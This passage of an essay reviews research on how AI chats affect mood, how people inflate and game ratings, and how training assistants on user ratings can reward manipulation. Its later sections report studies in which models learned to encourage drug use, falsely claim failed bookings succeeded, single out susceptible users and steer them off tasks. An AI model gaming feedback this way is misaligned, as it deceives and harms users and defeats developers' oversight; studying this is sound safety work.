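The model's predictions were rough, typically missing the actual rating by 23 points out of 100. A simpler version with one weight for all messages did almost as well, with a typical error of 24. The weight for the middle messages was not statistically significant. Nobody asked users what tone they expected, so the later "prediction errors" are changes in tone since the first message. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people who have begun to feel better will write more cheerfully.

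If the weights do reflect causes, they affect when an assistant would brighten a conversation. The first message has the largest weight, but the user writes it before the assistant responds. Of the messages an assistant can influence, the last has the largest weight and is closest to the rating box.

### Four weeks with warmer and colder models

A study lasting a single afternoon cannot show whether improvements in mood add up over a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University that can show this, at least for one trait. The trial recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

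The chatbot was a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, which the researchers altered with a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in one direction. Adding this vector made the model more "relationship-seeking," with replies that included jokes, simulated emotion, interest in the user and claims to have experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the replies formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five settings of the vector. They also assigned half the participants to discuss personal and emotional subjects, and half to debate government policy.

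People in the emotional half recorded their mood just before and just after each chat. Those with the warmer models felt 2.53 points better afterwards on a 100-point scale than those with the colder ones, adjusting for their mood beforehand (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.69). Mood after the warmer chats fell by 0.12 points per session, compared with 0.04 after the colder ones. If both declines were steady, the gap shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the last. The shrinkage is less certain than the gap, because the decline with the colder models was not statistically significant and the two rates of decline are close.

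At the end of the month, people who had used the warmer models were no better off. Emotional health, a score combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) between users of warmer and colder models. Social health, a score for loneliness and social contact, differed by 0.04 SD, which was not significant. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small benefit or harm. Most participants completed every session, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the result.

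If a developer had trained an assistant on ratings collected straight after each chat in this trial, those ratings would have favoured the warmer models throughout the four weeks and pushed the assistant towards warmth. Ratings collected once at the end would have favoured neither the warmer models nor the others, because the benefit of warmth had disappeared by then.

It would also have brought in whatever else comes with warmth. Users of the warmer models were sadder by 6 points out of 100 when the week's conversations finished, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In separate tests on standard benchmarks, the model's sycophancy score rose as the researchers turned the vector up, from 37% at the coldest setting they tried to 89% at the warmest. Kirk and colleagues saw a similar pattern in people's ratings of the chatbot itself. People rated the warmer models as more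 engaging, but the gap fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the last, so the researchers warn that ratings from single conversations overestimate how much people will like such a model in the long run.

After a month, people who had talked with the chatbot about their emotions had slightly worse emotional health than those who had talked about policy, by 0.06 SD, although they had liked the chatbot more at the start. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. Compared with that group, people who had talked about emotions for a month were no worse off, and those who had talked about policy were about 0.09 SD better off. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so this is only suggestive evidence that a month of talking about feelings did no harm but took up time that people could have used for more helpful conversations.

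### Advice on real problems

Users often bring an assistant problems that are unpleasant to discuss, whatever it says. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, but one in nine, chosen at random, discussed a hobby instead. Everyone answered the same questionnaires before the chat, immediately after it and two to three weeks later.

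Immediately after the chat, people who had received personal advice had lower wellbeing than those who had talked about a hobby, by about 0.09 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.15). The difference had disappeared by the follow-up, even though three-quarters of the advice group said they had acted on the advice.

In the journaling study, too, people felt worse after chatting about a problem than after chatting about something nice. Even with the chatbot's help, they were about 10 points less happy after discussing hurt feelings than after discussing gratitude. Painful topics produced the largest gains in that study, but those gains were relative to writing alone about the same topic.

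A rating taken at the end of a conversation would therefore penalise an assistant for helping with a hard subject, even when the help did no lasting harm. As with political questions, an assistant could avoid the penalty by changing the subject. A developer could correct for the topic the user started with, but it would be harder to correct for a topic the assistant had steered towards.

There was one small lasting benefit. In half of the advice conversations, the chatbot had personal details that the user had given beforehand. At the follow-up, these users reported higher wellbeing than the other users who got advice, by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08). But they did no better than people who had talked about a hobby. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so there is no way to tell whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

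### Weeks with an app and weeks without AI

The best evidence for lasting benefits comes from Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing, in which a chatbot checks in with users and suggests activities such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or to wait. By week six, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by 0.33 SD. They had also become less lonely and felt more resilient and more at home at their college. Mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing declined in the waiting group but held steady among app users.

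These surveys came every two weeks rather than at the end of a chat, so the result is more than a brief lift. It is also larger than any effect that remained after a month of the steered models. But students in the waiting group had nothing to do, so some of the benefit may come from taking part in any wellbeing programme. The app made no detectable difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers also work for the company behind Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. The students still had the app in week six, so the result doesn't show what happens when people stop using it.

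In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They were assigned to use text or voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects, but these assignments had little consistent effect. People who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and the trial had no comparison group that didn't use one.

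Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. Most of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. They were randomly assigned to stop for either two weeks or a single day, and a browser extension blocked the main services. Over the two weeks, the two-week group was 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, though the two-week group still reported using AI less.

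More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). This could have distorted the comparison, but an analysis that adjusted for it gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in. Going without AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing.

One trial found less loneliness with a chatbot, and another found less loneliness without one. Both could be right, because Flourish directs its users to talk to other people, while a general assistant answers questions they would otherwise have asked someone. Zhao and colleagues also point to a downside that no end-of-chat rating could detect. A user who gets a good recipe from an assistant will be pleased with it, and has no reason to consider that they would otherwise have called their mother to ask.

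| Study | Comparison | Right after a chat | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues | Chatting or journaling | Happiness about 9 points higher out of 100, and 18 on the darkest topic | Not measured |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder model | Mood 2.5 points higher out of 100 | No difference in emotional health after four weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobby chat | Wellbeing 0.09 lower | No difference after two to three weeks |
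| Cachia and colleagues | Wellbeing app or waiting | Not reported | Positive feelings 0.33 SD higher at week six, less loneliness, no change in depression or anxiety |
| OpenAI and MIT | Text or voice, and different subjects | Not among the main outcomes | Little consistent difference between groups; heavier users lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Not applicable | Less loneliness without AI, no clear change in emotional state |

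### From mood to life satisfaction

None of these studies includes a separate figure for life satisfaction just after a chat in its main results. Heffner and colleagues asked about life satisfaction only at the start. Luettgau and colleagues came closest. Their questionnaires included the wellbeing questions of the UK's Office for National Statistics, and the standard set begins with life satisfaction. But they combined the answers with those to dozens of other questions, including some about sleep and physical symptoms, and analysed the combined score.

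Multiplying a chat's effect on mood by a, the weight of mood in a life rating, still gives an estimate of the likely shift in the rating. This first requires converting happiness points into SDs. Since the sentiment model's typical error was 23 points, single happiness ratings probably have an SD of around 25 points. The estimates use the same SD for the mood scale in the four-week trial, which is a rougher guess. The estimates below take a as 0.2 points per SD of mood, and the last column uses the full range of a, from 0.1 to 0.45.

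| Comparison | Difference in mood | Likely shift in life satisfaction (0–10) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting or journaling, average topic | 0.36 SD | 0.07 points | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Chatting or journaling, hurt feelings | 0.72 SD | 0.14 points | 0.07 to 0.32 |
| Warmer or colder model | 0.10 SD | 0.02 points | 0.01 to 0.05 |

A single chat is therefore likely to move a life-satisfaction rating by less than 0.1 points through mood, and by perhaps 0.3 points at most. A user would not notice this change, and it is small compared with the roughly 0.5 points by which ratings vary from one ordinary occasion to another. The 0.05-point gain in the earlier example is plausible if one policy comforts upset users and the other does not. Making the assistant generally warmer would produce less than half that gain. A developer would need nearly 90,000 ratings per policy to have a good chance of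 detecting a 0.02-point difference, but that difference is still twice the 0.01 points that the example allowed for real improvement in the user's life.

An assistant trained to raise ratings could have a larger effect than the chatbots in these studies, which had no such training. The steering vector only made the model friendlier in general, the therapeutic prompt was a few sentences long, and both models are now old. But extra warmth may soon stop helping, since people liked the moderately warm setting best and the warmest one put them off.

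The estimate also leaves out every influence except mood. The thoughts a conversation brings to mind can affect ratings more than mood does, as happened with Gallup's political questions, and the two may have opposite effects. A kind conversation about debt, for example, could leave a user calmer but more aware of owing money.

Researchers could measure the total shift directly with a simple experiment, randomly assigning people to rate their lives either just before or just after an ordinary chat. To have a good chance of finding a difference of 0.07 points, they would need about 7,000 people in each group. Each group would be three times as large as the whole sample in the advice trial, but a popular assistant has that many users in a few minutes.

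## What do people do when they are judged by the ratings they collect?

The chatbots in those trials gained nothing when a user's mood improved. Drivers, app developers, teachers and hospitals benefit from high ratings and have had years to learn how to raise them. Their methods may well work on life-satisfaction questions too, because most of them influence the person answering or how the question reaches them, whatever the question is about. The sizes of the effects do not carry over, because these ratings are of a service rather than the rater's own life.

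### Five stars as the normal score

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer rates the freelancer from 1 to 5 stars. The average rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

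To find out whether the freelancers had got better or the employers had lowered their standards, Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of what employers thought. For ten months the platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave 3 stars or less in public during the same period. Among those who would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% still gave at least 4 stars. The average private score fell over these months, while the average public score for the same contracts rose.

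To study a longer period, the researchers used written comments. They fitted a model that predicted stars from the wording of early comments, then applied it to later ones. If employers had kept their old standards, the stars they gave should have matched the predictions. The comments had become somewhat warmer, but the stars had risen much more, and lower standards accounted for over half of the increase. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If people had also become more polite in their comments, lower standards account for an even larger share.

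Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings rise because employers don't like to harm freelancers. Once most freelancers have 5 stars, a 4 does damage, so a considerate employer gives a 5, which makes a 4 rarer and more damaging. The platform later provided a test of this explanation when it published each freelancer's average private score, in batches so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which answer. Employers had little reason to fear an angry reply, but the private scores began to rise at once, while the written comments changed little. Employers seem to have been protecting the freelancers rather than themselves.

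Freelancers didn't have to do anything for this to happen. A user who has grown fond of an assistant might similarly give a generous rating, even of their own life, if they believed a low one would count against the assistant.

Drivers' ratings are just as concentrated at the top of the scale. Filippas and colleagues cite research in which nearly 90% of trips with Uber's standard service in Chicago got 5 stars in early 2017. According to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), anything less than 5 puts an Uber or Lyft driver at risk of losing access to the platform. A driver who mentions this at the end of a ride is pleading for a high rating, but he is also accurately telling the passenger that a 4 could put his access at risk.

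One partial remedy is to word the top score so that it is harder to give out of politeness. *Picky Eaters* describes a randomised trial in an online labour market in which labels such as "the best I have ever hired" reduced rating inflation. Keeping scores private also helps, but apparently only while they have no consequences. Filippas and colleagues see a tension between giving ratings consequences and keeping them informative, and a rating used as a reward has consequences by design, whether or not the user knows it.

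### Rating prompts and missing reviews

An app developer can choose when to ask users for a rating. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises asking when users are most likely to feel satisfied, such as after they finish a task or a game level. The example code in Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* waits until someone has completed a process several times and then paused for a few seconds. Apple says the pause is meant to avoid interrupting people, but the code also means that people who gave up halfway don't see the request.

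Some developers went further, according to AppFollow's *How Apple's new guidelines will affect app average rating*. Their apps first asked users whether they liked the app, and showed the official rating request only to those who said yes. Other apps asked for a rating during set-up. According to RevenueCat's *Don't prompt ratings during onboarding*, some collected thousands of five-star ratings before users had done anything meaningful, and Apple now rejects new versions of apps that do this. Both companies sell services to app developers, so they know these practices well, but neither has measured how common they are.

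Apple limits each app to three rating requests per user in 365 days. MacRumors' *iOS 11 Requires Developers to Use Apple's New In-App Ratings API* (2017) reported that Apple had made its own standard prompt compulsory and let users switch such prompts off altogether. These rules reduce pestering, but developers still choose when to ask. If anything, having only three requests a year gives them more reason to save each one for a high point. The earlier estimate for life satisfaction was that always asking on the best of ten ordinary occasions would add about 0.7 points.

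A company can also collect honest ratings and then hide some of them. The FTC (2022), the US consumer protection agency, accused the online clothing shop Fashion Nova of suppressing reviews with fewer than four stars out of five, while presenting the remaining reviews as the views of all customers who had submitted one. In a hypothetical example, 50 customers give 5 stars, 20 give 4 and 30 give 2. Hiding the reviews below 4 raises the average from 3.9 to 4.7 without any change in the clothes.

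In the FTC's first case about hiding bad reviews, Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million, and the final order prohibits it from suppressing reviews. The company also had to display the reviews it had withheld for products still on sale, according to *FTC Holds Online Fashion Brand Accountable for Suppressing Negative Reviews*, a note by the law firm Hunton. D'Innocenzio (2022) reported in *FTC fines fashion retailer for suppressing negative reviews* that the company called the allegations inaccurate and deceptive.

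### Chocolate, cookies and grades

Nearly all North American colleges ask students to rate their teachers, and many use the results in decisions about hiring, pay and promotion. The psychologists Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee told The Harvard Crimson they had noticed that teachers often handed out treats around the time of these ratings (*Chocolate is a legendary aphrodisiac*, 2007). They decided to test whether the treats raised the ratings.

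*A sweet way for teachers to improve* (2022), an economist's blog post, quotes the method and main result of an experiment on teaching ratings. In the ninth week of term, students in three courses at the University of Illinois at Chicago rated their lectures on nine questions, from 1 to 5. In half of the discussion sections, the experimenter first passed round a bag of small chocolate bars, saying they were left over from another event so that students wouldn't credit the teacher with the gift. Students offered chocolate gave an average rating of 4.07, compared with 3.85 for the others.

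The reported effect of chocolate on student ratings was 0.33 SD, though the averages and SDs imply about 0.25. The p-value was 0.05, the usual threshold. The sample was 100 students, according to Leigh's *Surprise! Students Like Teachers That Give Them Candy* (2007), but the number of sections matters more. The Daily Northwestern's *Chocolates sweeten up student assessments* (2007) reports that each lecture course had two sections with the same teaching assistant, so the three courses had only six sections. With so few, one lively group could account for much of the difference.

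Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) ran a better experiment, reported in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*. They randomly allocated 118 medical students to 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine, and gave ten groups 500 grams of chocolate cookies each, or roughly 85 grams per student. Afterwards, 112 of the students filled in a 38-question form. The cookie groups rated the teachers 0.68 SD higher, the course material 0.66 SD higher and the course overall 0.51 SD higher. The overall score rose by only about 3%, from 217.2 to 224.5 points. The increase looks large in SDs because the students' scores were close together.

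These figures are probably too high. Treating all 112 students as independent gives the p-value of 0.008 for the overall score, but students in a group shared a session and could influence one another. A blog post named after the paper, *Availability of Cookies During an Academic Course Session Affects Evaluation of Teaching*, reports an average effect of 0.38 SD and notes that the study had only two teachers and no preregistered analysis plan. The teachers could presumably see the cookies and may have taught those groups more cheerfully. Since the students ate during the session, some may have rated it higher because they actually enjoyed it more.

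Wood, Kiggins and Kickham (2016), in *Food or Thought?*, found that chocolate had a very slight positive effect on ratings, which was not statistically significant, while students' perception of the instructor's political partisanship made a significant difference. The evidence on treats comes from a handful of small experiments with mixed results, much like the mood experiments of the 1980s, whose effects shrank when researchers used larger samples. Treats could plausibly have a small effect, but not one as large as half a standard deviation.

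Timing may also affect ratings. *Student evaluations of teaching and the development of a comprehensive measure*, a review of teaching ratings in medical schools, reports that students who fill in the form at the end of the week often give more positive scores.

Teachers can also seek better ratings by giving good grades. Students who expect a higher grade tend to give higher ratings, and Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, argues that teachers respond to this incentive. But good teaching could also explain the correlation, by raising both grades and ratings. A fairer test compares many teachers who teach the same course in parallel, with the same final exam. If students learn more from highly rated teachers, those teachers' groups should do better on the exam.

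An influential 1981 review found a correlation of 0.43 between students' ratings of their teachers and their exam results. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, pooled 97 studies and found a correlation of 0.23. Small studies tended to report the highest correlations, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 0.12. Among the 34 studies that controlled for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.07). A correlation of 0.12 would mean that ratings account for about 1% of the differences in learning between groups, and the −0.06 estimate is consistent with no relationship.

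Popular teachers may still teach well, since exams measure only part of what students gain, and teachers of a single course may be too alike for any measure to separate them. But a college that promotes teachers for high ratings cannot assume that their students learn the most. Uttl and colleagues suggest that colleges focused on learning may want to stop using ratings to judge teachers. Jee made a milder proposal in The Sundial's *Many people love chocolate, but could it change your mind*. He didn't want to discourage treats, but wanted students to fill in the forms under controlled conditions.

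### Hospitals and the HCAHPS survey

American hospitals work under the most detailed rules of the three settings. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of public health insurance for older people, runs HCAHPS, a survey of patients' experience in hospital. The scores published in April 2026 came from about 2.32 million patients at 4,349 hospitals, according to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026). Since October 2012 the scores have counted towards the incentive payments that many hospitals receive, as CMS explained when it applied to renew the survey.

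The survey used to include questions about pain. During a national opioid addiction crisis, critics feared that hospitals would find it easiest to improve these scores by prescribing more opioids. The worry is reasonable, because a patient feels the relief before the questionnaire arrives, while dependence may show only later. However, the last version of these questions formed a measure called "Communication About Pain", and staff can communicate well without prescribing anything. Habit and the patient's condition may also influence a doctor's prescribing far more than a survey that few patients will fill in.

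CMS removed the pain measure for patients discharged starting in October 2019. Removing it ended any incentive the questions had created, but does not show that the questions had changed how doctors prescribed. One drawback is that the survey no longer records how well hospitals talk to patients about pain.

Other protections govern how patients are surveyed. Hospitals or their contractors must draw a random sample of eligible patients every month, so a ward cannot select only grateful patients. According to CMS's *2022 HCAHPS FAQs* (2022), patients can be contacted no earlier than 48 hours after discharge, which gives any lift in mood from a nurse's kind farewell at least two days to fade. Eighteen approved outside companies handle 99.98% of the surveys, and the staff who cared for a patient must not learn whether that patient replied.

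CMS also fixes the order of the questions and adjusts scores for how patients take the survey, because people are somewhat more positive by phone than by post (CMS, *HCAHPS FAQ*, 2023). Stanford Law School expected its teaching ratings to remain comparable when it moved most evaluations online and changed some of the wording. Ho and Shapiro examined 34,328 forms in *Evaluating Course Evaluations* and found that the old and new ratings were not comparable.

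The rules on persuasion are in CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024). Hospital staff may not:

- wear buttons that read "10" or "Always", which are top answers in the survey
- tell patients that the hospital hopes for a particular answer or would benefit from it
- offer any incentive for taking part
- ask patients similar questions before the survey arrives
- put up posters claiming that doctors and nurses "always" listen carefully.

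Hospitals may still ask patients how to improve their stay. The final version of these rules took effect in January 2025, and CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) did not change them. Such a specific list suggests that CMS had either seen these tactics or expected them, but it doesn't show how often hospitals used them.

Even under these rules, random sampling determines who receives the survey but not who replies. CMS asks each hospital for at least 300 completed surveys over four quarters, and it warns against using the scores to compare wards or individual staff because most have too few replies for a reliable comparison.

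### Five kinds of tactic

The practices in the three settings fall into five kinds.

| Tactic | Example | Does it need intent? | Rule or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the mood | Chocolate before the form | No | A delay of at least 48 hours (HCAHPS) |
| Choose the moment | A prompt after a finished level | No | Survey dates outside the hospital's control (HCAHPS) |
| Choose whom to ask | A prompt only for people who like the app | Sometimes | Random sampling (HCAHPS) |
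| Plead for a score | A "10" button on a uniform | Usually | A ban (HCAHPS) |
| Lower the standard | Five stars for any acceptable job | No | Labels such as "the best I have ever hired" |

In the equation for a rating, a treat raises mood (M), and a well-timed prompt collects the rating when M and the context effect (C) are already high. The equation doesn't cover pleading, which may lead a person who judges their life a 7 to write 9 as a favour. An assistant could also lower the standard for a 9 by persuading users to expect less of their lives.

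Choosing whom to ask leaves every person's rating as it was and still raises the average. If p is each person's chance of giving a rating, the average of the collected ratings differs from the true average by

Cov(p, R) / p̄

where Cov(p, R) is the covariance, which is positive when people with higher ratings are more likely to give one, and p̄ is the average chance. Suppose half of an assistant's users would answer 8 and half would answer 6, so that the true average is 7. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second see the question and answer it, the covariance is 0.1, the average chance is 0.5, and the collected average is 7.2.

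Some of these tactics require intent. Someone at a shop has to decide to hide reviews below four stars, and a nurse who pins on a "10" button knows it is meant to influence ratings. But an app can leave out unhappy users by accident if it asks for a rating only at the end of a task that frustrated people abandon.

The remaining tactics can spread through trial and error. A developer can try the prompt in ten places and keep the one with the best ratings, without any theory of why it works. One lecturer may bring biscuits to the last class simply to mark the occasion, and another may be a lenient marker by temperament. If a college promotes people for high ratings, and these habits raise ratings even slightly, both will become more common among senior staff. Employers in the labour market together made 5 stars nearly meaningless without intending to. Even pleading can spread this way, when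 a hotel teaches all its receptionists the parting phrase of the one with the best scores. Training an assistant also consists of trying things and keeping what scores well, as described step by step in the next section.

CMS allows hospitals to do things meant to provide care or promote patients' wellbeing, and forbids those "primarily intended to influence" how patients answer or which patients respond. An inspector can apply this test of purpose to people, because a hospital has to explain why its nurses are wearing the buttons. The test would be little use for a trained assistant that ends every conversation on a cheerful note, because its developer may never have planned the habit. The developer could judge it only by comparing its effects on the ratings and on the users.

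## How could an assistant learn to raise ratings without improving lives?

An assistant could come to end every conversation cheerfully because cheerful endings earn slightly better ratings and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Similarly, a college can end up with many lenient senior lecturers if students rate lenient lecturers slightly higher and the college uses those ratings to decide promotions.

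Suppose a model is trained to increase the life-satisfaction ratings users give at the end of a chat. Because it picks words partly at random, it might end one chat in ten by recalling something the user is proud of, and the others with a list of next steps. If users answer 7.1 on average after the proud memory and 7.0 after the list, the update makes proud memories a little more common, and the next round of training starts from that higher rate. This can happen without the model intending to raise ratings or knowing any psychology, as long as its behaviour varies in a way that correlates with the ratings.

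Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how fast such a habit grows. They were interested in unjustified agreement, but their result covers any behaviour. A common form of training seeks high reward while penalising the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and β is how hard the training pushes. If warm endings earn Δ points more than other endings, and all endings of one kind earn the same, then

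new odds of a warm ending = old odds × e^(βΔ)

In the example, Δ is 0.1 points and the old odds are 1 to 9. With a β of 10, the share of warm endings rises from 10% to 23%. With a β of 30, it rises to 69%, so even a gap this small can make warm endings more common than not.

Under the formula, optimisation can strengthen a behaviour but cannot create it. If the model never ends a chat warmly, the odds of a warm ending are zero and stay zero. This limit is little protection against warm endings, which chatbots already produce, but it is better protection against elaborate plans. An untrained model would hardly ever, by chance, find out the survey date and arrange a nostalgic chat the evening before.

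In practice, endings of the same kind earn different rewards, and strong training gives the most weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that a behaviour can therefore spread even if its average reward is no higher than that of other behaviours, as long as it occasionally earns an extremely high reward.

### Two routes to a higher rating

A conversation can raise a user's rating by improving their life. The assistant gives advice, the user acts on it, something improves, and some weeks later the user judges their life to be a little better. A conversation can also raise the rating by leaving the user in a good mood, or with pleasant things in mind, just before they answer. In the rating equation, the first effect raises L, and the second raises aM and bC.

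Either route can raise the rating, but improving the user's life takes more steps, and any of them can fail. The user may ignore good advice, or follow it and still not get the job. This route also takes longer, and Anderson and colleagues argue that as the delay grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful and immediate.

Suppose a user wants to borrow money from her brother to save her café. Policy A points out that the café loses money on every lunch it serves and helps her plan a shorter menu. Policy B sympathises and ends by asking about the day the café opened. The figures below are invented, except for a, which is 0.2 points per SD of mood, the estimate from the larger mood experiments.

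| | Policy A: useful but uncomfortable advice | Policy B: a warm ending on a happy memory |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mood straight after the chat | −0.2 SD | +0.5 SD |
| Change in L after a month | +0.10 points | 0 |
| Change in a rating given straight after the chat | −0.04 points | +0.10 points |
| Change in a rating given after a month | +0.10 points | 0 |

Training favours reminding a user of a happy memory if she rates her life straight after the chat, but favours giving her advice if she rates it a month later. A mood effect of a tenth of a point is enough to reverse the ranking of the two replies.

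A mood gain of 0.5 SD is optimistic, since chatting beat journaling by about 0.36 SD on average. But even with a gain of 0.25 SD, policy B would score +0.05 against policy A's −0.04. The table also favors policy A by assuming that a single conversation improves a life by 0.10 points, which few do. Even if all of that improvement came before the immediate rating, policy A would score only +0.06, still below policy B's score in the table. Policy A would then score higher only if a were below about 0.14, near the bottom of the plausible range.

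Collecting both ratings does not solve the problem by itself. With equal weight on each, policy A averages +0.03 and policy B +0.05. The later rating needs about 58% of the weight for the advice to score higher. It may get much less, because fewer people answer a survey a month later. If half of users answer immediately and a quarter answer after a month, a developer who pools the answers gives the immediate ones two-thirds of the weight.

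Policy B's advantage is also easier to detect. With an SD of 1.5 points, a developer would need about 1,800 immediate ratings per policy to have a good chance of detecting the 0.14-point gap, and about 3,500 delayed ratings per policy to detect the 0.10-point gap in the other direction. At the response rates above, collecting them would take 3,600 conversations per policy for the immediate ratings and 14,000 for the delayed ones, plus a month's wait.

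*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, a developer could release more than 140 versions before the first one-month rating came in.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the experiments closest to this loop. They started with a small, safety-trained open model from Meta. Other language models simulated the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated the process.

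In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and some gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. In another, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft, and to say that failed bookings had gone through. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, which, like the other behaviors, went against its safety training.

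Williams and colleagues then changed most of the therapy users so that they preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and gave such encouragement only to them. It still did so when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. The other 98% got appropriate advice, and the model scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than before training. For life ratings, the equivalent would be an assistant that cheers up only the users whose ratings follow their mood, who tend to be more troubled.

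The researchers tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A filter on wellbeing conversations might likewise catch false reassurance but miss a tactful change of subject.

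When the trained therapy model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this is weak evidence about whether the model intended to manipulate. But it suggests that reading the model's stated reasons would not let a developer rule out that it was gaming the ratings.

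The users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance that some would reward bad advice. The results therefore show that training can find and exploit a weakness in users, but not how many real people have it. The conversations were also short. When the researchers rewarded the model over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had over one or two. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for longer conversations improve.

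Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models of different sizes, with half of the users susceptible. They measured how much more harmful or flattering each model became with susceptible users than with the others. Larger models did better in the therapy setting (rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84). But they did worse when users asked a general chatbot for advice about a harmful step they were considering (+0.81) and when users asked political questions (+0.72).

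Further experiments traced the difference to two features of the settings. The therapist role seems to have made larger models more cautious. In the general setting, the only sign that a user was susceptible was a message that sounded eager for approval, and larger models were better at noticing this tone, which is also common among people who ask an assistant for advice. When the researchers gave the general chatbot the therapist role, stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the difference in tone, the results came close to those in the therapy setting.

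Safety training gave some protection. Two medium-sized models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest models that had it. But the models' behaviour before the experiment did not predict what they would learn. Three models from one family all initially treated both kinds of user alike, yet the smallest of the three later became more exploitative than even smaller models. A developer could therefore test an assistant before training it on ratings, find no problem, and still end up with a manipulative assistant.

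The models could raise their scores without doing harm. In both advice settings, they could do so by asking the user questions, and many of the larger models in the therapy setting found safe ways to score well. All 11 models were small and are now old, so it is unclear how the most capable current models would behave.

### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, used feedback from real users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts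 for each version.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The goodbyes came from the training data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often give one to close a conversation on a pleasant note. The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

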